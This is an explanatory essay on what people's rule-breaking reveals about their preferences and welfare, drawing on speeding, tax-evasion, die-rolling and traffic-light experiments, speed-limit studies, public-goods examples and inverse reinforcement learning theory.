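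A sensible account of a real person has to describe their biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A theory that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong the bias is and why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine, and it needs similar details for every other bias. People also disagree, both between cultures and within them, about what counts as a mistake. The policy doesn't settle these disagreements, so someone has to choose. These details and choices make the program longer, so a preference for short programs counts against the sensible account.

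The argument has two weak points. First, the length of a program depends on the computer language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, although there is no settled definition of a reasonable one. Second, their claim that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones is, as they say, a conjecture, which they support only with informal arguments. But the problem of the perfect minimiser doesn't depend on that conjecture, because turning a sensible theory into its opposite takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two are about equally simple in any language that handles minus signs easily.

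Most people would dismiss the minimiser at once, because they know that drivers dislike fines and that a driver who slows down at cameras is trying to avoid one. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make such judgements all the time and often make the same ones. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions may well be right, but an observer has to supply them and can't infer them from the driver's behaviour.

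Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is useful but loose, because the driver's values are facts about her, even if we can't determine them from her behaviour.

### Nearly correct assumptions

An observer who accepts that he needs a theory of how people turn values into actions might settle for one that is roughly right. This is what researchers do in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring from behaviour a reward function that the behaviour would serve. One common theory, optimality, is that people always choose the best option by their own lights. A more forgiving one, called Boltzmann rationality, is that they choose better options more often. On that theory, the probability that someone takes action a in situation s is proportional to

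exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is how good the action is for her in the long run and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If using the bus lane is $10 better for a driver than staying out, and β is 0.1 per dollar, she will use it about 73 percent of the time.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong such theories can be before the observer infers the wrong values. Their strictest test is whether the inferred values rank every possible policy in the same order as the person's real values. An easier test is whether the same policies are best under both sets of values.

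The optimality theory fails even the easier test if it is wrong in any way. But an observer who uses Boltzmann rationality will still identify the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To get the whole ranking right, though, he can be wrong only about β. If he thinks a driver is more careless than she is, for example, he will overestimate how strongly she prefers one option to another, but he will still be right about which one she prefers.

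None of the standard theories passes either test in general if the observer is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or about how her actions affect what happens next. Both mistakes are easy to make about rule-breakers. The benefit of speeding, for example, comes weeks before the fine. Suppose a driver is exactly indifferent about using the bus lane, with a gain of $40 and an expected fine of $30. If she gives the future fine its full weight, her moral cost is $10. If she gives it half weight, the fine counts as only $15 today, so her moral cost must be $25. The observer's estimate of her moral cost therefore depends on his guess about how much she discounts the future, and likewise on his guess about how the cameras work.

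In this example, a small mistake about patience would produce only a small mistake about conscience. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that something similar was true in general. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that the inferred values can be very far from the person's real values, however close the observer's assumed discount rate is to the true one.

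Different values can fit the same choice because some rewards cancel out. Suppose a person counts a reward that comes one step later at 90 percent of its value today. Suppose also that she gets a bonus of 900 points for entering a certain situation and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. When she enters, the penalty counts as 900 points, so the two cancel and her behaviour doesn't change. The observer therefore can't tell whether they are part of her values. But if her true rate is 91 percent, the penalty counts as 910 points and she is 10 points worse off. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, she would be 10,000 points worse off. Because they can be any size, there is no limit to the harm that a one-percentage-point mistake in the rate can do.

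Skalse and Abate also show that small errors about the behaviour itself can be just as damaging. Under a wide class of theories, including Boltzmann rationality, people with very different values can behave in almost the same way. An observer who estimates someone's behaviour from a limited number of trips will always be slightly wrong, and may mistake that person for someone with very different values.

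These results concern the worst case, and an economist could reasonably reply that no actual driver attaches a million points to entering one stretch of road and another million to leaving it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer who considers only plausible values may eliminate the troublesome cases. Wolff in effect did this when he assumed that drivers care about time, fuel, fines and accidents. But the restriction works only if the driver's real values are among those the observer allows, and Wolff's list does not include a moral cost.

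### Removing the risk of getting caught

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by designing the choice themselves. If they ensure that nobody can catch the rule-breaker, the expected sanction is zero. If they make the gain a fixed cash payment, they know roughly what it is worth. Someone who still declines to break the rule is giving up money for a reason other than fear of punishment.

The best-known design is a die-rolling task that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013. According to *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), each participant rolls a die under a cup, looks at it privately and reports a number. She is paid according to the number she reports, not the one she rolled. The experimenter typically never learns what any participant rolled, but knows how often each number should come up.

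Suppose 600 people take part and a reported six pays the most. About 100 should roll a six. If 200 report a six, and everyone who lies claims a six, then about 100 of the 500 people who rolled something else lied, or about 20 percent. The experimenter can estimate how common lying is, but can't identify who lied or tell how the 100 people who really rolled a six would have behaved with a worse roll.

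Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) analysed 90 studies of tasks like this, and Capraro and colleagues cite their analysis as evidence that people tend to be honest even when it costs them money. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) report that people in honesty tasks forgo, on average, 75 percent of the money they could have gained. Very different populations could produce that average. Three-quarters of people might never lie while the rest claim the maximum, or everyone might exaggerate a little.

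People may also report honestly for different reasons. One participant may hate lying. Another may not want to look like a liar, since a report of six looks a little suspicious even when nobody can prove it false. A third may feel bad about taking the experimenter's money.

Uri Gneezy designed a game that helps isolate the last of these motives. A sender knows which of two options pays a receiver more and sends a message about it, and the receiver then chooses. People were less willing to bring about a given division of the money by lying than by choosing it directly. Concern for the other person's income can't explain the difference, because the sums were the same. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, discuss versions in which a lie would benefit both players equally, yet a significant proportion of people still told the truth. This is good evidence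 that some people dislike lying itself.

Gächter and colleagues studied rule-breaking that doesn't even involve a lie. In their main task, a participant moves a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finishing line. She starts with 20 units of money and loses one every second. She reads in the instructions that the rule is to wait at the red light until it turns green, and that she will earn the most by going as fast as possible. She can cross on red without penalty. She is alone and anonymous, and nobody else gains or loses from her choice. Waiting costs her about half of her money.

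Most people waited. The four sets of experiments had 14,034 participants, and Gächter and colleagues also report several other studies.

| Task | Participants | Followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, online, no questions about the payoffs | 4,970 | 70.0% |
| Traffic light, online, with questions about the payoffs | 2,762 | 57.8% |
| Abstract version without a traffic light, online, with questions | 1,251 | 59.7% |
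| Traffic light, laboratory, Nottingham students | 103 | 60.2% |
| Traffic light, online, Americans | 363 | 58% |
| Abstract version, online, Swedes | 192 | 55% |
| Putting balls in the lower-paying of two buckets, five countries | 1,138 | 56% |

The questions about payoffs, which checked that participants understood what waiting would cost them, lowered the rate by about 12 percentage points. Some of the people in the first row may therefore have waited because they hadn't noticed the cost, but well over half presumably had noticed it. The similar rate without a traffic light suggests that people weren't just following a habit from real roads. In a study that gave the same people the bucket task twice, a month apart, the rates were 60.8 and 62.2 percent, and individuals behaved fairly consistently.

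These results rule out several explanations that the speeding and tax data leave open, including fear of a fine and concern for the people whom rule-breaking harms. In the decision equation, anyone who waited knowingly had a moral cost at least as large as the money she gave up. The equation gives only a minimum moral cost for her and only a maximum for anyone who crossed on red. To find the amount at which a person switches from waiting to crossing, an experimenter would have to vary the money lost by waiting, as an observer could vary the fine for using a bus lane.

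Gächter and colleagues think the remaining motives are respect for the rule itself and a wish to do what others do or approve of. They note that people can care about others' expectations even when alone. To separate the two motives, they asked participants whether they would follow the rule if various percentages of other people followed it or disapproved of breaking it. Someone who follows it regardless counts as respecting the rule for its own sake. About a quarter of people do so, according to *One in four people will always follow rules* (2025), an article about the research in the student newspaper The Boar. If that figure is right, much of the rule-following in the table depends on what people believe about others.

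Capraro and Perc argue that in anonymous games people mainly follow their own standards of right and wrong, not their beliefs about what others approve of. In one study they cite, telling participants what third parties thought they should do made them more generous only if their choices were public. This doesn't directly contradict Gächter and colleagues, because giving money away isn't the same as waiting at a light. But it leaves doubt about whether the people who waited cared about others' opinions or about a standard of their own that they expected others to share.

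The experimenters may also have influenced the result, since they announced the rule and paid the participants. Online workers might have worried that breaking the rule would lower their approval rating or lose them their payment. Gächter and colleagues take the similar rates of rule-following in physical laboratories as evidence against this, although participants there may also want to please the experimenter.

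A person's moral reluctance to break a rule also seems to vary with her surroundings and with how the choice is worded. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, found that seeing other people break a rule led participants to break it more often. Capraro and colleagues cite a study of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by letting the other down. People cooperated at different rates when the options were called "I cooperate" and "I cheat" instead of A and B, even though the payoffs were the same. A driver who speeds on a road where everyone speeds may therefore appear to have no scruples about it, even though she would be reluctant to speed on a quieter road.

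The results of these experiments may be consistent with those of the Danish audits. If someone's moral cost is about $10 whatever the stakes, she will wait at a pretend traffic light even though she loses a few coins by waiting, and she will also hide $5,000 of income that nobody else has reported. If her moral cost grows with the amount she would gain, she may go through the light but report the income. The laboratory tasks involve only small sums and the audits don't measure moral costs, so we can't learn from either which sort of person is more common.

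With the pretend traffic light, unlike a real one, there is also no benefit to anyone when other people wait. That makes the task a clean test of respect for rules as such, but it removes the distinctive feature of a collective rule, which is that people benefit when others follow it. A driver in the bus lane gets through quickly because most drivers stay out of it, so she may want the rule to keep applying to everyone else.

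## Wanting an exception and wanting a different rule

A driver who slips into the bus lane decides only where her own car goes. Her choice shows that she wants an exception for herself, which doesn't mean she wants the rule changed for everyone.

### Ten neighbours and a shared road

Suppose ten neighbours share a private road, and their rule is that each pays $10 a year towards repairs. Every $10 of repairs is worth $3 to each of the ten, including the one who paid.

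| Number who pay | Each payer's net gain | Each non-payer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | $20 | – |
| Nine | $17 | $27 |
| Four | $2 | $12 |
| One | −$7 | $3 |
| None | – | $0 |

If k of the other nine pay, a neighbour who keeps her money gets 3k dollars, and one who pays gets 3(k + 1) − 10, or 3k − 7, dollars. So she is $7 better off keeping her money, however many of the others pay. But if all ten reason this way, they get nothing, when they could have had $20 each by all paying.

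By keeping her $10 while the other nine pay, Fay has chosen $27 over $20. Whether she likes the rule depends on a choice nobody offered her, between the $20 she gets if everyone follows it and the $0 she gets if there is no rule and nobody pays. She may well like an exception for herself best, then the rule for everyone, then no rule at all.

Gil also keeps his $10, but he hardly uses the road, so each payment is worth only 50 cents to him. If all ten people paid, he would get $5 worth of road for his $10. Unlike Fay, who behaves the same way, he would therefore rather abolish the rule.

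More generally, suppose each payment is worth b dollars to someone. She gains by not paying if b is less than 10. She prefers having a rule that everyone follows over having no rule if 10b is more than 10, or b is more than 1. Anyone whose b is between 1 and 10 will break the rule for gain and also want it to exist. An observer who sees her break it learns only that b is below 10.

A vote would be better evidence, but Fay's vote would still depend on what she expects the others to do. Suppose the neighbours vote on an $8 fine for anyone who doesn't pay. The fine is larger than the $7 gain from not paying, so Fay and everyone like her would pay. If she thinks nobody will pay without the fine, she should vote for it, because she would get $20 instead of $0. If she thinks the other nine will pay anyway, she should vote against it and keep her $27.

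### People who keep the rule

*Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) makes a similar point about people who cooperate. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the neighbours' problem but only two players. In a common version, two prisoners each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, they get two years each, and if both confess, they get ten each. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 20 years. Each will serve less time if he confesses, whatever the other does.

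Suppose neither confesses, because both believe that you shouldn't let your partner down. An observer who reads preferences directly from choices will conclude that each man would rather serve two years than go free at his partner's expense. Sen pointed out that this may be false, since each may prefer to go free and simply not act on that preference. Peacock notes in *Conclusion* that Sen stressed the two men do better by their true preferences when they behave as if they had different ones. They serve two years each instead of ten.

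In the same way, if all ten neighbours pay for the road, it doesn't follow that any of them would rather have $20 than $27.

Sen developed the idea in *Rational Fools* (1977). As Peter and Schmid explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), he separated narrow self-interest from two other motives, sympathy and commitment. Someone acts from sympathy when other people's welfare affects her own, as when hearing about torture makes her feel ill and she tries to stop it. She acts from commitment if hearing about torture doesn't make her feel any worse off, but she thinks it is wrong and tries to stop it.

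The difference affects what an observer can infer about Fay's welfare. If she pays her $10, she ends up $7 poorer and the other nine gain $27 between them. If she enjoys their gains enough that each dollar is worth more than about 26 cents to her, paying leaves her better off, and an observer who says that she prefers to pay is also right about her welfare. But if she pays from commitment, she does so because it is her share, and she would have been happier keeping the money, even allowing for how she feels about her neighbours.

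In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd lists contributing to public goods, voting and telling the truth among Sen's examples of commitment. She adds that Sen didn't think commitment was always admirable, since people can be loyal to a group with a bad cause.

A sceptic could say that Fay pays only out of self-interest, because she wants her neighbours to trust her. Cudd answers that people sometimes feel moved by a reason rather than by their own desires. She also argues that economists who have agreed to talk about mental states have no theoretical ground for insisting that people always aim at their own welfare. But people's reports of their own motives are weak evidence, so her answer doesn't establish how common commitment is. The traffic-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues provide better evidence, because many participants waited for the green light even though they were anonymous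 and had no neighbours to impress.

### Whether payoffs already contain every motive

The game theorist Ken Binmore would say that Sen has misunderstood what a payoff is. Payoffs are the numbers assigned to each player for each outcome, and Binmore thinks they should already reflect everything that motivates the player, including commitment. The $20 and $27 in the road example are only sums of money. If Fay pays when she could have kept her $10, then doing her share must be worth at least $7 to her, and her payoffs should include that. By the same reasoning, two prisoners who knowingly stay silent were not in a prisoner's dilemma.

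According to *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011), Binmore goes further and defines payoffs in terms of choices. To assign a prisoner's payoffs, the theorist asks what the prisoner would do if he knew that his partner had stayed silent. If he would confess, the theorist gives confessing a larger number. On this view, it is a mistake to say that he confesses because his payoff is higher, since the payoff is higher only because he would confess.

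Lehtinen agrees that a theorist should put every motive into the payoffs before analysing a game and not add new ones halfway through, and that rational players in a true prisoner's dilemma will confess. But he denies that people's choices in a game can define their payoffs, because players control only their own moves, as in Rubinstein and Salant's matching game. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Darcy can choose whether to propose to Elizabeth but not whether she accepts, so no choice of his could reveal which answer he prefers.

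Choices can even suggest the wrong ranking. In another of Lehtinen's examples, the first player goes left or right, and the second player then picks one of two outcomes. If she goes right, the second player could pick her favourite outcome, worth 3 to her, but he prefers one worth 0 to her. If she goes left, he will pick an outcome worth 2 to her. Knowing this, she goes left. An observer who read her choice as a ranking of outcomes would conclude that she prefers the outcome worth 2 to the one worth 3.

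Binmore can reply that he means hypothetical choices, the ones people would make if they could pick between outcomes directly. Lehtinen considers this the more plausible reading of Binmore and accepts that payoffs can describe such choices. But revealed preference was attractive mainly because it relied on observable behavior, and hypothetical choices can't be observed.

Lehtinen also points out that if we may ask what a prisoner would do if he already knew his partner's decision, we may equally ask whether he would rather that both confessed or both stayed silent. He would choose silence for both. Lehtinen uses this to argue that theorists should leave out hypothetical choices when working out how people will play a game. But the second question is the right one for finding out what people think of a rule, and a prisoner's confession doesn't show how he would answer it.

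Binmore's advice is a sound way to record choices as payoffs, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. If we have only seen Fay keep her money while the others paid, we can give that outcome a higher payoff for her than paying. We still need other evidence of how much worse she thinks it would be if nobody paid.

### When states chose the speed limit

The speeding-based estimates of the value of time treated each driver's speed as a choice about her own trip. A legislature that raises the speed limit changes how fast everyone may drive, so its decision looks more like a choice between rules.

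In 1974, during an oil crisis, Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph. In 1987 it allowed states to raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstate highways, and 40 states did so almost at once. *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) estimated how the higher limit affected travel times and deaths in the 21 adopting states with complete data.

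Ashenfelter and Greenstone had to rely on the change in the law because ordinary variation in speed is misleading. Their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), found almost no correlation between speeds and deaths, presumably because drivers slow down where a road is dangerous. The new limit made people drive faster for a reason unrelated to how dangerous the road was. To separate its effects from other trends, they compared rural interstates with other roads in the same states and with roads in seven states that kept the old limit.

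Speeds rose by about 4 percent, or 2.5 mph, and fatality rates rose by roughly 35 percent. Drivers and passengers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error about a third as large.

This figure is an upper bound on what economists call the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $15 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. A state that put the value at $1 million or $1.5 million would accept a new limit that saved $1.54 million of time per death, but a state that put it at $3 million would refuse. Adopting the limit therefore shows only that the state put the value below what it gained per death. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also tried to estimate the value itself, but their results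 were too imprecise to be much use.

Even the upper bound holds only on average. Estimates for the 21 individual states ranged from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and chance alone could explain the spread.

### Whose preference a state reveals

A state doesn't have preferences the way a driver does, so Ashenfelter and Greenstone must assume that lawmakers knew how a higher limit would affect travel times and deaths, and that the state's decision reflected the preferences of a driver and voter near the middle of the range. They think both assumptions are plausible. A widely circulated National Research Council report had set out the evidence in 1984, and no state that raised its limit later reversed the decision.

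The second assumption is weaker than it sounds. A legislature that follows the middle voter would raise the limit to 65 if everyone wanted it, but also if 51 percent of voters slightly preferred it and the other 49 percent were terrified of it. The figure of $1.54 million can't be used to tell two such states apart, and it isn't an average of what their residents would pay for safety.

Voters may also have had reasons unrelated to trading time against deaths. If an increase of 2.5 mph was about 4 percent, average speeds must already have been around 60 mph, so the typical driver was breaking the old limit. Some of those drivers may have wanted a 65 mph limit mainly to stop worrying about tickets.

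The federal government threatened states with financial penalties if too many drivers exceeded the 55 mph limit, and Lave and Elias argue that states may have responded by changing where they sent their police patrols. A state could have raised its limit partly to free its officers for other work.

Lave and Elias also point out that an unreasonably low limit on one road sends some drivers to other roads. In Oregon before the change, comparable rural non-interstate highways had more than four times as many fatal accidents per mile driven as rural interstates. If the higher limit drew drivers onto the interstates, some deaths there replaced deaths elsewhere, and the new limit added fewer deaths overall than estimated.

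### Faster for drivers, worse for everyone together

A higher speed limit does harm besides deaths in crashes, much of it to people who aren't in the car. Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, measured the effects of increases in California, Oregon and Washington in 1987 and 1996. Where the limit rose by 10 mph, traffic went 3 to 4 mph faster, accidents rose by 9 to 15 percent, and fatal accidents rose by 34 to 60 percent. Carbon monoxide near the affected roads rose by 14 to 24 percent, and fetal deaths in nearby areas rose by about 9 percent.

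Van Benthem found that the costs to society were two to seven times the benefits, using a range of official values for time and for preventing deaths. In his central case for Oregon and Washington, faster travel was worth $156 million a year and cost $345 million, even without counting the effects of pollution on adults.

He also calculated how low the value of a statistical life would have to be for the 65 mph limit to be worthwhile. This threshold depends heavily on which costs are included.

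| Costs included | Worthwhile if a statistical life is worth less than (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deaths in crashes | $5.08 million |
| Also injuries and damage in other crashes | $3.70 million |
| Also fetal and infant health | $2.78 million |
| Also fuel and climate damage | $1.96 million |
| Also adult health | $0.87 million |
| Only the costs to the driver herself | $6.02 million |

The last row is for a driver who ignores the harm she does to others. She counts the whole cost if she crashes alone, but on average only half the cost of a two-car crash, and she doesn't count the pollution. According to van Benthem, many drivers would gain from going faster if only these costs were counted, although society as a whole would lose.

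The finding about society is fairly secure. Some people will object to counting a late fetal death at the full value of a life, as he does, and he says the effects on adult health are very uncertain. But even if we count only crashes, the threshold is $3.70 million, about half the $7.4 million that the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance implied in the same dollars. Adding fuel and climate damage would lower the threshold further.

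The finding about drivers is more fragile. The average driver would lose by going faster if safety is valued at $7.4 million, so van Benthem relies on the fact that many people value it less. He also values an hour at the full average after-tax wage. When he uses the lower values recommended by the Department of Transportation, the threshold below which a driver gains from going faster drops from $6.02 million to $2.36 million. Wolff also estimated the value of time at well below the full wage, and if he is right, far fewer drivers stood to gain.

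Van Benthem suggests two possible reasons why so many states wanted higher limits if they did so much harm. Governments may have responded to what drivers wanted for themselves, since city residents could drive faster on rural freeways without breathing the extra fumes. Lawmakers also may not have known about many of the costs, because official documents hardly mentioned pollution and most of the evidence on its health effects came later.

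Both suggestions make it harder to treat a state's decision as its residents' considered choice of a rule. Lawmakers could have known about the extra road deaths, as Ashenfelter and Greenstone assume, and still been unaware of much of what they were accepting. And voters can support a rule because other people will bear part of the burden, which is also why Fay keeps her money. The neighbours' vote on a fine avoided this problem because it affected nobody outside the ten.

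### "What if everyone did that?"

People often object to free riders by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Philosophers and psychologists call this universalisation. Under this test, the free rider would compare $20 with $0 instead of $27 with $20.

The test can condemn an act that does no harm by itself. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied such cases in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020). In one story, people fish in a lake, and a man considers using a new hook that catches more fish. The fish population will survive if a few people use the hook but die out if many do. The experimenters varied how many of the others also wanted to use it.

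Participants were less willing to accept the man using the hook when many others wanted to do the same, even though one more hook would not empty the lake. Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern in children. They explain this pattern by proposing that people imagine what would happen if everyone who was interested felt free to act the same way. Considering only interested people avoids a familiar problem with asking what would happen if everyone did something. It would be a disaster if everyone became a dentist, but there is nothing wrong with becoming one, because few people want to.

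These experiments are good evidence that many people can tell an exception from a rule and care about the difference when they judge others. The experiments are weaker evidence of how people behave. Someone can agree that the lake would be ruined if everyone used the hook and still use it herself because she expects the others to hold back. Even so, people's answers about everyone's conduct are better evidence of which rule they want than their own behavior when nobody else is watching.

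The answer also depends on how we describe the act. "What if everyone drove at 80?" and "What if everyone with a dying passenger drove at 80?" can both be asked about the same trip, and most people would answer them differently. To choose between the descriptions, we have to decide whether an exception is justified, and universalisation doesn't settle that.

### When the trade-off depends on other people

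In the road example, Fay gains $7 by not paying, however many of the others pay. But with real rules, the gain from breaking them often depends on how many other people follow them. For example, jumping a queue may be embarrassing if nobody else does it, while waiting may be foolish if everybody else jumps ahead.

Crokidakis (2026), in *The propensity for disobedience*, builds this into a mathematical model. Let d be the share of people who break a rule. Each person gains B by breaking it and avoids the effort of complying, C, but faces an expected sanction of pF, where p is the chance of punishment and F is the fine. She also faces disapproval, s, if she breaks the rule, and earns a good reputation, R, if she keeps it. Both matter less as more people break it. The net advantage of breaking the rule is

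B + C − pF − (s + R)(1 − d)

Crokidakis uses B = 1, C = 0.2, F = 5, s = 0.3 and R = 0.6. If the chance of punishment is 15 percent, the advantage of breaking the rule is 0.45 − 0.9(1 − d), where d is the share of people who break it. When 10 percent of people break the rule, the advantage is −0.36, so a person does better by keeping it. When 90 percent break it, the advantage is +0.36. The person's tastes and the fine are the same in both cases.

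Suppose an economist wants to know how large a private gain would tempt her to break the rule. With these figures, B must exceed 1.36 when 10 percent of people break it, but only 0.64 when 90 percent do. An economist who studied her in the second situation would therefore report a threshold less than half as large as the one reported by an economist who studied her in the first. Each would have measured her trade-off rate correctly, but at only one level of compliance.

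Crokidakis also considers rules that become less advantageous to break as more people break them. In this version, the advantage is B + C − pF − R − αd, where d is the share of people breaking the rule and α measures how quickly the advantage shrinks as that share grows. With α = 0.2 and a 10 percent chance of punishment, the advantage is 0.1 − 0.2d, which falls to zero when half of people break the rule. A bus lane could work this way, because it gets slower as more drivers use it.

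Crokidakis assumes that rule-breaking spreads whenever rule-breakers do better than people who comply. With the first set of figures, the share of rule-breakers falls to zero if it starts below 50 percent and rises to 100 percent if it starts above. With the second set, it settles at 50 percent wherever it starts.

He hasn't fitted the model to any data, and he assumes that everyone is alike and responds to the behaviour of the whole population. Real people differ and pay more attention to those around them. But the first version fits experiments by Bicchieri and colleagues, in which participants broke a rule more often after seeing others break it.

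In the first version, two towns with identical residents and fines could end up with opposite habits. If 40 percent of people in the first town started out breaking the rule, everyone there would end up keeping it. If 60 percent did so in the second, everyone would end up breaking it. On Crokidakis's figures, people in the second town would each get a payoff of 0.25, while those in the first would get 0.40. People in the second town would all be better off if everyone kept the rule, but anyone who started keeping it alone would get −0.2. Their rule-breaking therefore wouldn't show that they cared less about the rule than people in the first town.

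## Whether the choice shows what is good for the rule-breaker

Fay ends the year with $27 instead of $20 because she kept her money while her nine neighbours paid for the road. Few people would deny that she is $7 better off. It is harder to tell whether the driver who does 80 is better off. She saves three minutes and 45 seconds but uses extra fuel and runs some risk of a fine or a crash, and the main evidence that this trade was good for her is that she made it.

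### Preferring something and being better off

One way to link her choice to her welfare is to hold that being well off consists in getting what you prefer. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of this view. The first counts what the driver actually prefers when she chooses. The second counts what she would prefer if she had complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Fumagalli defends a version in between, which counts the preferences she is able to form from accurate information and careful judgement, even if she doesn't know everything and isn't perfectly consistent. None of the three requires her to feel pleased when she gets what she prefers.

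The alternative is to treat preferences as evidence of welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare can't consist in satisfied preferences, because people sometimes prefer things for other people's sake, and because false beliefs can lead even a selfish person to prefer what is worse for her. But they think economists can manage without a theory of welfare, because when people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them, their preferences are reliable signs of what is good for them.

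So the evidential view sets two conditions, self-interest and good judgement, and good judgement depends on being well informed.

### Self-interest

Rule-breaking for gain meets the first condition better than most choices do. Someone who gives to charity, votes or pays her share of the cost of a road may be acting from what Sen calls commitment, in which case her choice is poor evidence of what is good for her. Rule-breaking for gain is by definition done for the person's own benefit, and a tax evader who hides $1,000 seldom does so out of duty.

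A conscience makes the evidence from rule-breaking stronger. In the bus-lane example, a driver breaks the rule when her gain is larger than the expected fine and her moral reluctance combined. If her beliefs are correct, she is better off even after any guilt she feels. If she feels no guilt and merely thinks that using the lane is wrong, her welfare rises by more than the calculation suggests.

The choice to keep the rule, by contrast, doesn't reliably show what is good for the person who makes it. Ana stayed out of the lane only because of her moral cost. If that cost reflected commitment rather than guilt, using the lane would have left her $10 better off, and an observer who inferred her welfare from her choice would wrongly conclude that staying out was better for her.

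Some choices do not show what is good for the person who makes them. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch sets out a later version of Hausman's view, which assumes that people have true beliefs about their options, are competent at judging what is good for them, and choose with the aim of improving their own well-being. Hersch points out that the third assumption does not hold for a smoker who knows she would be better off quitting but lacks the willpower. It may also not hold for a driver who speeds up because someone has just overtaken her.

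### How much time the driver thinks she saves

Whether the speeding driver meets the second condition depends partly on arithmetic. If she drives a distance D at speed V₂ instead of V₁, she saves

D × (1/V₁ − 1/V₂)

Over 10 miles, going from 30 to 40 mph saves five minutes, while going from 60 to 70 mph saves only 1.4. Drivers tend to underestimate the first saving and overestimate the second, a pattern the researcher Ola Svenson called the time-saving bias. In one of his studies, people preferred a road improvement that raised average speeds from 70 to 110 km/h over one that raised them from 30 to 40 km/h. Over 10 km, the improvement they preferred saves about three minutes, compared with five for the other.

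According to Peer (2010), in *Exploring the time-saving bias*, Svenson found that people's answers fit a different formula:

c × D × (V₂ − V₁)/V₂

Here c is a constant. Peer gives the example of driving 20 km at 60 km/h instead of 40, which saves ten minutes, though people would judge the saving to be about seven. That implies a c of roughly one minute per kilometre. With this value, the formula predicts that drivers will think going 70 mph instead of 60 saves 2.3 minutes over 10 miles, when it actually saves 1.4. It also predicts that the driver who does 80 instead of 70 for 35 miles will expect to save seven minutes, nearly twice the true figure.

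This could easily turn a good exchange into a bad one. Suppose a minute is worth 20 cents to her, and the extra fuel, fines and crash risk cost her $1. She expects to save $1.40 worth of time and saves only 75 cents' worth, so speeding leaves her 25 cents worse off. If the costs had been 60 cents, she would have been 15 cents better off. She would have driven at 80 in both cases. (An economist who assumed that she knew the true saving would also overestimate the value of her time.)

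But the formula describes how people typically answer questionnaires, and a commuter may know her own road better. Most of Peer's questions also started from low speeds. His 79 drivers underestimated the time saved by 8 percent for a truck, 15 percent for a train and 24 percent for a tractor, but overestimated it by 16 percent for a cheetah speeding up from 50 km/h over 100 metres.

Underestimating the time saved by driving faster can also lead to speeding. In an experiment in Peer's *Speeding and the time-saving bias*, drivers imagined speeding up from 40 km/h to arrive on time. Those with a strong bias gave much higher estimates of the speed they needed than those with a weak bias. A driver with a strong bias wants to be punctual but chooses a higher speed than she needs.

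*The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior* (Tscharaktschiew, 2016) uses German highway data to estimate what the bias costs drivers in extra fuel and accident risk. A novice driver who expected to drive a moderate distance each year would be willing to pay about €500 to €1,500 to be free of it for life. If a driving course could cure the bias, that would justify raising its price by at least a third. The cost per kilometre is at most 1.2 euro cents, or about 68 cents on a 35-mile trip, and far less if drivers are worse off for arriving early or late.

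Tscharaktschiew also found that the burden on the individual disappears if we count the extra fuel-tax revenue as returning to drivers. But a driver would get her share whether or not she herself sped, so for her the extra fuel is still a cost of speeding.

The losses look larger in total. Scientific American's *Speeding may be costing drivers far more than a ticket* reports an estimate by Will Northrop's team at the University of Minnesota that Americans would save $22 million a day in fuel, at 2021 prices, by not speeding. AutoGuide calls the reward for speeding an illusion and reports that keeping to the limit would add an average of 54 seconds to a day's driving of 28.6 miles.

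These figures leave open whether speeding is worthwhile for the average speeder. If 200 million people drive that far each day, each spends 11 cents on fuel to save 54 seconds, or about $7 an hour. That is less than the $10 to $12.70 that Wolff estimated an hour is worth to drivers. But fines and crashes would raise the cost, and the bias may have inflated Wolff's estimate, so the average speeder could gain or lose slightly.

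### What the tax evader knows

There is less direct evidence about tax evaders' beliefs. The Danish taxpayers who received letters threatening an audit reported more income, but the letters announced a higher chance of an audit, so the response doesn't show that people had misjudged the earlier chance.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) offers a more general guide, listing five conditions under which people's choices are likely to diverge from their interests. The paper is about savings and investments, so the applications to rule-breakers below are plausible guesses rather than findings.

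| Condition | Speeding driver | Tax evader |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | May just be keeping up with traffic | May never get round to declaring a second income |
| Complexity | Few options, but misleading arithmetic | Tax law, penalties and the chance of an audit |
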